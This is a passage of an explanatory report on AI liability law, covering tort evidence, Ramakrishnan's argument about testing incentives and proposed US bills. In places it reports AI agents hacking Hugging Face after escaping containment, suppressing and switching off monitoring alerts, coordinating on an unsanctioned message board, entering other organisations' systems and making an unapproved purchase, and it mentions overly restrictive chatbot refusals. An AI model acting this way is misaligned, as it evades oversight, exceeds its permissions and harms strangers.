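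Results on the third test, less harm, are mixed. The August measures did not prevent a research model from gaining limited internet access in September, which led to the second pause. According to California's complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that some agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Finding these failures may be a sign of better monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after California sued, describes stricter measures: the most advanced training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. It is too early to say how many attacks these measures will prevent.

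### Medical malpractice

Better evidence comes from fields in which liability changed for some defendants but not others, which lets researchers separate its effect from general trends. Medicine has the most studies. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared the two groups, and also studied what happened when military hospitals closed and service members went to civilian doctors, whom they could sue. Hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care when patients could not sue, and those patients did not do measurably worse. The threat of liability had apparently led to extra tests and treatment that did little for health.

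A 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues covered 37 studies and reached a similar conclusion. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. Most of these studies compared higher and lower levels of liability, for example before and after a state capped damages, so they don't show what would happen if liability disappeared.

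Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) found more favourable results in a study of American births. Complications rose after states capped damages for pain and suffering, but fell after states limited joint and several liability. They attribute the fall to doctors becoming more accountable for their own mistakes under the second reform. How the law divides liability may therefore matter as much as how much liability it imposes.

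Malpractice law deters doctors only weakly, partly because so few victims sue. Researchers who examined about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 identified 280 patients injured by negligence, only eight of whom had filed malpractice claims. Doctors also carry insurance, and its price depends mainly on their specialty and location, not their own record.

A large AI developer differs on the second point, since it may have to pay claims itself. On the first point, deterrence could be weaker for AI developers than for hospitals, because an injured patient knows which hospital to ask, while many people harmed by AI do not know that AI was involved.

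### Products and medical implants

In 2010 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell questioned whether products liability is worth having for widely sold products. They argued that customers avoid products with a bad safety record and regulators punish dangerous ones, so lawsuits add little incentive to make products safer. They reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no good statistical evidence that liability had made any of them safer. They also estimated that each dollar paid to a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

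John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell were too optimistic about markets and regulators, and that a lack of statistical proof does not show that liability has no effect. They also argued that products liability has value apart from deterrence because it lets people hold a company to account for injuring them. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their critics had produced no better evidence of safety gains, and that a system this expensive needs such evidence.

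The data favor Polinsky and Shavell in this exchange, but their argument applies only partly to AI. A chatbot's customers can leave if it gives them bad advice. But the father who gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice is not the cloning company's customer, and Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's test. Market pressure protects non-customers only to the extent that harming them damages the company's general reputation. AI is also much less regulated than aircraft or vaccines, so deterrence depends more on liability.

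Liability can change what companies build, sometimes for the worse. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after a Teflon-coated jaw implant made by a company called Vitek failed. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting fell by roughly a third after these events, relative to patenting of other medical devices. Patenting of the plastics did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress shielded most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

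The same problem could plausibly arise in AI supply chains. A developer that earns $50 a month from a small medical software company, but could owe millions if that company harms a patient and cannot pay, is in much the same position as DuPont and may refuse to serve medical customers at all. The comparison is weaker where the model itself causes the harm, because an AI developer can change its model, while the plastic's maker had little control over the implant's design.

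But the same two economists also found that companies patented more technology to reduce radiation doses after news in late 2009 that CT scanners had given some patients far too much radiation. The bad publicity had made buyers care about safety, and companies competed to supply it. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) similarly found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research on new products, and very high costs with less. These studies do not show whether more liability would increase or reduce research at AI companies.

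### Whether liability rewards alignment

Aligning its AI is only one way for a company to reduce its legal costs. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, assumes that companies at least partly weigh the cost of safety measures against the claims they expect. A company that does so will prefer the cheapest way to avoid claims, whether or not it prevents harm.

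Suppose a model's bad advice does $10 million of harm a year to its users, and the developer expects to pay for $2 million of it. The developer can change its contract so that injured users recover only half as much. It can also either install a filter or retrain the model.

| Measure | Cost per year | Harm prevented | Liability avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | $20,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
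| Filter | $600,000 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Retraining | $4,000,000 | $9,000,000 | $1,800,000 |

Retraining is best for society as a whole, since it prevents $9 million of harm at a cost of $4 million. But it would save the developer only $1.8 million, so the developer will not do it. The filter would be worthwhile by itself, but once the contract has halved the remaining liability, it saves the developer just $500,000, so the developer skips it too. If the developer had to pay for all the harm and could not limit its liability by contract, it would choose retraining.

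Warnings can also weaken deterrence, because a developer that can avoid liability by printing a long notice has less reason to fix the system's faults. Herbosch argues that developers should tell users about an AI system's limits, and that users who ignore a danger they understand should bear some responsibility. This makes sense for a doctor who treats a patient solely on a chatbot's analysis, but Herbosch accepts that complex systems are hard to explain in a warning.

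These shortcuts work badly against claims by strangers, who have signed no contract and read no warning. Liability for harm to strangers therefore gives developers the strongest incentive to change what a system does. Even then, containing the system may be the cheapest reasonable precaution. A developer that tests a hacking agent on isolated machines has met its duty to the outside world without making the agent any more trustworthy. But when an agent has to work on live systems, improving the model's behavior is one of the few ways left to prevent harm.

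OpenAI's August announcement included alignment work as well as isolation. The company said it was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and limits, improving the reward systems that discourage unsafe behaviour, and applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training. A good liability rule should encourage this kind of work, but OpenAI did not connect it to liability in the announcement.

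Negligence law rewards good testing records. In its answer to the Raine suit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "thorough testing", including tests related to users' mental health. The Raines allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. A manager who knows that a jury may compare such accounts has a reason to let the safety team finish its tests. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that following best practice offers real legal protection. That argument is weaker under strict liability.

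Developers can also shape their testing records to look good in court. The advocacy group LASST is already using agents' written reasoning against OpenAI. A developer could deprive future plaintiffs of such evidence by training its models not to write incriminating sentences, but the models might then behave just as badly and be harder to supervise. Courts would have to look at what the agents did and at whether the developer had made their behaviour harder to see.

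### Ramakrishnan's argument about looking for risks

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that liability can discourage developers from learning how dangerous their systems are. Suppose a company is considering a month of tests to find out whether its agent ever deletes strangers' files. If the tests find nothing, the company gains some evidence of care. If they find a problem, it must spend money on a fix or release an agent it knows to be dangerous. If the agent later deletes someone's files, the test report would help the victim prove that the harm was foreseeable and that the agent caused it, and it might support punitive damages. A narrowly self-interested company might therefore prefer not to run the tests.

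Makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products have faced the same temptation. But regulators can require many of those companies to test and report, while AI developers have had no comparable regulator. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes the problem especially serious for AI, because the companies hold so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he now considers government requirements, with independent checks, urgently necessary as well.

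Ramakrishnan's argument has several good answers, though none removes the problem. One is that a company that investigates can use its diligence as a defence. OpenAI's expert evidence about its efforts to reduce errors helped it defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but points out that the same record gives opposing lawyers more to attack.

A company that didn't know about a danger can still be liable for negligence if it should have known. A jury could find it careless not to run an obvious test. The victim must then show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would have acted on the result. Gabriel Weil thinks this will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan is less worried, because judges have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when it would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs.

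Strict liability, which Weil prefers, would remove one reason for developers to avoid learning about their models' risks, but Ramakrishnan shows that others remain. Evidence of recklessness would still increase punitive damages, and evidence of what a model can do would still help prove causation. His best example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals use the model through the developer's own service, its logs may identify the model, but there may be no such record if they download it. A strictly liable developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by publishing the weights, even though that is more dangerous. Under negligence, that choice could count as careless.

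Lawsuits also produce information as well as suppressing it. Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private plaintiffs' investigations had helped start some car recalls. Discovery in the suits against OpenAI could likewise reveal warnings the company would not have published. But plaintiffs can only uncover records that exist, so discovery is a poor substitute for tests the company never ran.

The events of 2026 support part of Ramakrishnan's argument. The California Attorney General argues that OpenAI should have foreseen this cyberattack because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years. The complaint also cites the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but other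 developers may well conclude that the company that published the most became the state's first target. California also says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the losses of control the company knows of. That refusal fits Ramakrishnan's prediction, although security, privacy and ordinary litigation tactics could also explain it.

OpenAI has nevertheless kept looking for safety problems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report them. Two months later, on the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. A company that mainly feared creating evidence would not invite outsiders in. OpenAI may have judged that hiding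 problems would hurt its reputation more, or that outside review would look good in court. Either way, the incentive Ramakrishnan describes is not strong enough to stop all investigation by a company under intense public scrutiny. It could be much stronger at a smaller developer that nobody is watching, and counts of incidents would not show the tests that developer never ran.

He also argues that the threat of damages can make a company close to bankruptcy more reckless, which adds to the judgment-proof problem. A developer that learns it has caused a disaster may expect to lose everything in court in a few years. In the meantime, it has little left to lose by taking more risks, and rushing out a profitable new model might earn enough to save it.

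### Over-deterrence

Liability deters too much when it makes a company give up something that does more good than harm. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. He planned to relax some of the limits. ChatGPT refused some of those users' requests because of this caution, which may also have protected other people. Character.AI's ban involves a similar tradeoff, because some of the teenagers it shut out were using the characters to write stories or practise a language.

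Companies also withdraw features without a court order or even a lawsuit by the person affected. At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, but kept it available to developers through other channels. Starbuck had sued Google only days earlier, so it may have been thinking about liability, but the senator's letter is the more obvious cause. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions for the public. If so, little was lost by removing it from the website, since developers could still use it.

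Lawsuits can drive companies out of a market. In the 1980s, parents sued the makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough over alleged brain injuries. According to a later Supreme Court opinion, two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund and limits on lawsuits. The vaccine also protected unvaccinated children by slowing the spread of disease, but the manufacturers could not charge for that protection.

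Herbosch and Ramakrishnan see the same gap between private and public benefits in AI, so a developer that had to pay for every accident might withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. Ramakrishnan answers that negligence law lets judges refuse to recognise a duty of care when liability would burden the community too much. Judges may decide this wrongly, and the people who would have benefited from a withdrawn feature are seldom in court to object.

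## Proposals to change liability law for AI

Legislatures can change liability rules before anyone sues, while judges can adjust them only case by case. Several members of Congress have proposed such changes for AI. Most of their proposals address one reason claims fail today: it is unclear whether software is a product, no person intended the harm, or the company took reasonable care. Scholars have also looked for ways to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for. Other proposals would instead protect developers from lawsuits or compensate victims without requiring them to sue.

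None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

| Proposal | Who would pay, and for what | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers, for harm by AI products | Negligence, broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
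| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers, for hacking by agents | Separate tests of knowledge and care | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm to third parties | Strict liability | Draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Developers of the largest models, for catastrophes | Strict liability | Model text for states, July 2026 |
| Weil's punitive damages | Companies whose smaller accidents reveal a larger risk | Extra damages without proof of malice | Academic proposal |
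| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI, instead of its developers | Immunity for developers that disclose | Introduced in the Senate, June 2025 |
| Compensation fund | The industry, through a levy | No fault needed | General idea |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin (D) and Josh Hawley (R) wrote the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) to settle by statute that AI systems are products. Bexis (2025), a blogger on drug and device litigation, lists four claims the bill would create against developers: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which are rare in software.

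A plaintiff could prove a design defect by proposing a reasonable alternative or by showing that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes don't fully explain this one. That would help a plaintiff if an agent deleted their files and nobody could reconstruct why. The developer could reply that agents also delete files because users give them vague instructions or too much access.

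The bill treats deployers more leniently than developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, explains that a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would dismiss the deployer from the case unless the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, in which case the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed.

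A publisher that built its audiobook service on Lovo's software, for example, could have to pay for defects in that software now that Lovo is bankrupt. The publisher could ask Lovo for reimbursement but would probably get little back. The rule gives victims someone to collect from and gives businesses a reason to check whether their AI suppliers carry insurance. But the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates the product, even for personal purposes. Read literally, that definition could make someone who runs a bankrupt company's agent at home pay for a defect they could not see or fix.

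The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. For example, a term that capped a tool maker's liability at $1,200 for a customer's $1 million loss would probably be void. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill and another of Hawley's would together set back American AI and the economy. Bexis complains that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had found a company liable. That objection isn't very strong, because plaintiffs would still have to prove their cases under the bill.

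### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The federal hacking statute is poorly suited to misconduct by AI agents because it generally requires intentional access. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says he would not look to the statute in its current form for such incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees because he thinks only the first company whose agents hacked someone could plausibly say it did not know this could happen.

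According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Anthropic reported soon after OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had entered three organisations' systems. Those incidents support Kajunju's argument, but they are better evidence of carelessness than of intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that a particular agent is about to do so.

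Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to close this gap by amending the statute. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for the two groups, each carrying both criminal and civil liability:

- An operator, the person or business running the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
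- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The operator test is hard to apply as described, because recklessness is a human state of mind. Hawley gave a clearer explanation, saying that the bill would make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But a "should have known" test for developers requires less than recklessness, so the standard for developers will depend on the bill's final wording.

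Almost any agent that writes software can now do some hacking, so most developers would meet the knowledge part of their test. Liability would then depend mainly on whether the developers' safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case. That seems a fair basis for damages, but it is a harsh basis for prison, which Murphy says executives could face, because criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. Bailey raised the further difficulty that hacking laws are supposed to apply to every technology in the same way.

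Reports conflict over whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* only that they planned to. Hawley's news release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

### Strict liability for developers

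Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue. In the earlier example of the agent that tidies online storage, the developer would have to pay the stranger whose database the agent deleted, if the law covered lost data.

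The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, proposes strict liability only for disasters. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any state could adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives, so judges would not have to decide whether to create that exception themselves. It defines a catastrophe as any of the following, with the first, second and fourth counted over as long as twelve months:

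- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, a threshold that states could change. It exempts independent deployers, users and universities, though they could still be liable under other laws. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. This provision weakens one of Ramakrishnan's objections to strict liability, which is that a developer could reduce its legal risk by publishing a model's weights.

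The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. That is a good reason for strict liability, but it applies just as well to smaller accidents. Under the proposal, if a model caused 99 deaths in a year, the families would have to prove fault or a defect, but if it caused 100, none of them would. The threshold does spare developers from paying for every everyday error, which makes them less likely to withdraw useful products.

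The model bill also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

The organisation has written a companion bill for less extreme cases. It would classify the most powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

### The Hugging Face attack under two bills

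If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face again after the AI Agent Accountability Act became law, OpenAI would be both operator and developer. Hugging Face could easily show that OpenAI knew the agents could hack, because OpenAI was testing that ability. The dispute would be about safeguards. OpenAI's decision to resume testing after its agents had escaped would count against it. So would its monitoring, because, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

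The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably change nothing for this incident, because no one died, nobody has reported $1 billion of damage, and a website for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. If the agents had instead shut down a region's water supply, the bill would let the victims recover damages without showing that OpenAI had been careless.

| | Negligence law now | AI Agent Accountability Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
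|---|---|---|---|
| What Hugging Face must prove about OpenAI's conduct | Lack of reasonable care | Lack of reasonable safeguards, and that OpenAI knew or should have known the agents could hack | Nothing about care |
| Can it recover investigators' wages? | Disputed | Probably | No, because the harm is too small |
| Likely value of the new law to Hugging Face | | A much clearer claim | None |

The Hawley and Murphy bill would be an improvement mainly because the hacking statute covers investigation costs, which would let Hugging Face avoid the economic loss rule. But the statute excludes claims for negligent software design, and the senators' test for developers is close to negligence. The senators would have to remove or narrow that exclusion, or OpenAI would rely on it.

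The bill would probably not help Hugging Face with the July attack. The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it occurred, and courts presume that new civil liability applies only to future conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a larger risk, even if nobody at the company acted maliciously or recklessly. Companies would then pay for potential catastrophes before they happen. The proposal fits cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the damage was modest but the failure of control behind it could have done far more harm.

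Consider, with invented figures, a company with $10 billion whose agents have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100,000. The other $99.9 million of expected harm gives it no financial reason to be careful. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a $5 million accident. To make the company bear the missing $99.9 million, a court would award punitive damages after that accident of

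$99.9 million ÷ 0.1 = $999 million.

The company could pay this, and it would have a reason to reduce the larger risk, because halving the chance of disaster would halve the punitive award and save about $50 million in expected damages. A precaution that prevented only the small accidents would not save as much, because the court would divide the uninsured risk among fewer cases and each award would be larger.

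Weil's proposal has the same constitutional problem as Polinsky and Shavell's damages multiplier, although it covers future harms that no company could pay for, whereas the multiplier makes up for past harms that escaped liability. The award in the example is about 200 times the compensation, far above the ratios the Supreme Court normally accepts. In 2007 the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil's supporters could cite a 1993 decision that upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the Court has since become stricter.

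Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. One expert might put the chance of the disaster at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, and using the second estimate would cut the award from $999 million to about $10 million. Neither expert would have much data. A legislature could reduce the disagreement by setting the figures itself, but it would face the same lack of evidence.

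Some disasters may happen without a smaller accident first. If the first sign of a dangerous model were a pandemic, courts would have had no earlier lawsuit in which to award damages for the risk. A company that expected to pay a billion dollars in damages for a minor accident would also have a strong motive to hide it, which adds to Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will avoid learning about their risks. The proposal would work better alongside a duty to report accidents and an insurance requirement, which Weil also favours.

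### Immunity in return for disclosure or audits

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect AI developers from lawsuits over tools that professionals use. If a doctor, lawyer or engineer relied on an AI system while serving a client, the client generally could not sue the developer over the system's error. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the system works and what its limitations are. The bill would not protect developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, and it excludes self-driving cars, according to NBC News.

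The reasoning is that a professional can judge when to trust a tool and already owes the client a duty of care. That works well when a lawyer files a brief without checking the cases a chatbot invented. But if a radiologist follows an AI system that misses a tumour, and any careful radiologist would have done the same, the radiologist is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient receives no compensation.

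Legislatures could also offer immunity to developers that pass an independent audit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), by an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls such offers the "carrot" because they encourage companies to be open about their practices. Developers would have less reason to avoid testing if they did not have to fear their test reports being used against them in court.

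If passing an audit shielded developers from liability, the effect on safety would depend on the audit. A developer would pay for a $200,000 audit that saved it $2 million in expected liability. But after passing, it would save nothing in damages by spending another $50,000 on a precaution that would prevent $500,000 of harm. A narrower law could make passing the audit create a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence that the company ignored a specific danger. Developers would then keep some of their incentive to make further improvements.

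### No-fault compensation funds

A compensation fund would pay victims without deciding who was at fault, an approach Haykel calls the "net". Developers might pay a levy on their revenue, and a victim would only have to show that an AI system had caused a loss the fund covered.

A compensation fund would suit losses too small to sue over. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Suing would have cost far more than the journalist lost. A fund could also help the father who lost $9,000 to a scammer he could not find, but he would have to show that the caller had used AI. If the fund accepted his word, victims of ordinary scams would have a reason to claim that AI was used on them too. It would be simpler to compensate scam victims whether or not AI was involved,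 as Britain's rule for banks does.

A flat levy does little to encourage care, because careful and careless companies with the same revenue pay the same. The fund could charge companies more if their systems caused more claims, but it would then have to identify the system behind each loss, which is one of the problems the fund was meant to avoid. Those charges would also come too late to deter a company from a risk that could destroy it.

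American nuclear law offers a partial model for handling AI disasters. Each nuclear operator must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a pool. The insurance and pool together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that amount. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to monitor one another's safety, since they would share the cost of an accident. But only a few companies develop frontier AI, and $16 billion would cover a small part of the largest losses people fear.

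### Federal preemption of state tort law

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Most tort law is state law, so a federal statute meant to give AI companies one set of rules could also remove victims' claims.

The RISE Act would displace state law most directly, since immunity from civil liability would be of little use to a developer if clients could still sue under state law. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would displace state law only where it conflicts with the Act, and would let states offer stronger protection.

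The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, falls between them. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development. A state version of the Future of Life Institute's bill would be much more likely to be blocked, because it targets the development of AI models. The draft leaves this unclear, and a sentence expressly preserving tort claims would prevent long disputes.

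Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would create claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The bill would override some state AI rules but allow states to enact stronger ones. The firm adds that the bill's savings clause may leave general state law largely intact.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care helps a victim only if she can sue when a company breaches it. If Congress let only a federal agency enforce the duty and also displaced state claims, victims could have fewer rights than they do now.

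### Liability, regulation or both

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, holds a similar view. An advantage of liability is that a company facing damages can choose its own precautions and change them at once, while regulators would have to predict which ones a fast-changing technology needs. Republican senators such as Joni Ernst also worry that regulation would let China move ahead.

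But this position assumes that creators are liable under current law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who will pay. If lawsuits are to be the main deterrent, gaps such as the intent requirement in the hacking statute matter more, and Bessent's argument becomes a reason to pass something like the Hawley and Murphy bill. According to Roll Call, however, Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House. The administration has not relied on lawsuits alone. At the end of September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", and in October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and fix the harm.

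Others want AI regulated before it causes harm. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, argues that Congress cannot depend on voluntary commitments. An opinion article on Common Dreams calls for enforceable limits on what agents may do, mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment. The case for acting early is strongest for disasters that no company could pay for, and weaker for errors such as a chatbot's mistake about a fare, which a small claims tribunal can remedy afterwards. Rules written in advance can also become outdated, or favour large companies that can afford to comply.

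The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that tort law is flexible enough to deal with new technology, but he also asked Congress to impose strict liability when AI-related cyber incidents cause death or serious injury, and to create a right to sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by AI agents. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's two draft bills combine liability with regulation. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier to sue developers, while the Great American AI Act would make large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that federal officials could set minimum quality standards.

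The two drafts could reinforce each other. Audit reports and incident records would give plaintiffs evidence they often lack, and the prospect of damages would encourage companies to do more than the minimum. But plaintiffs would benefit only if they could get those records. A developer facing strict liability might also describe its accidents to regulators as vaguely as the law allowed. Congress could reduce that temptation by penalising late or misleading reports more heavily than honest ones.
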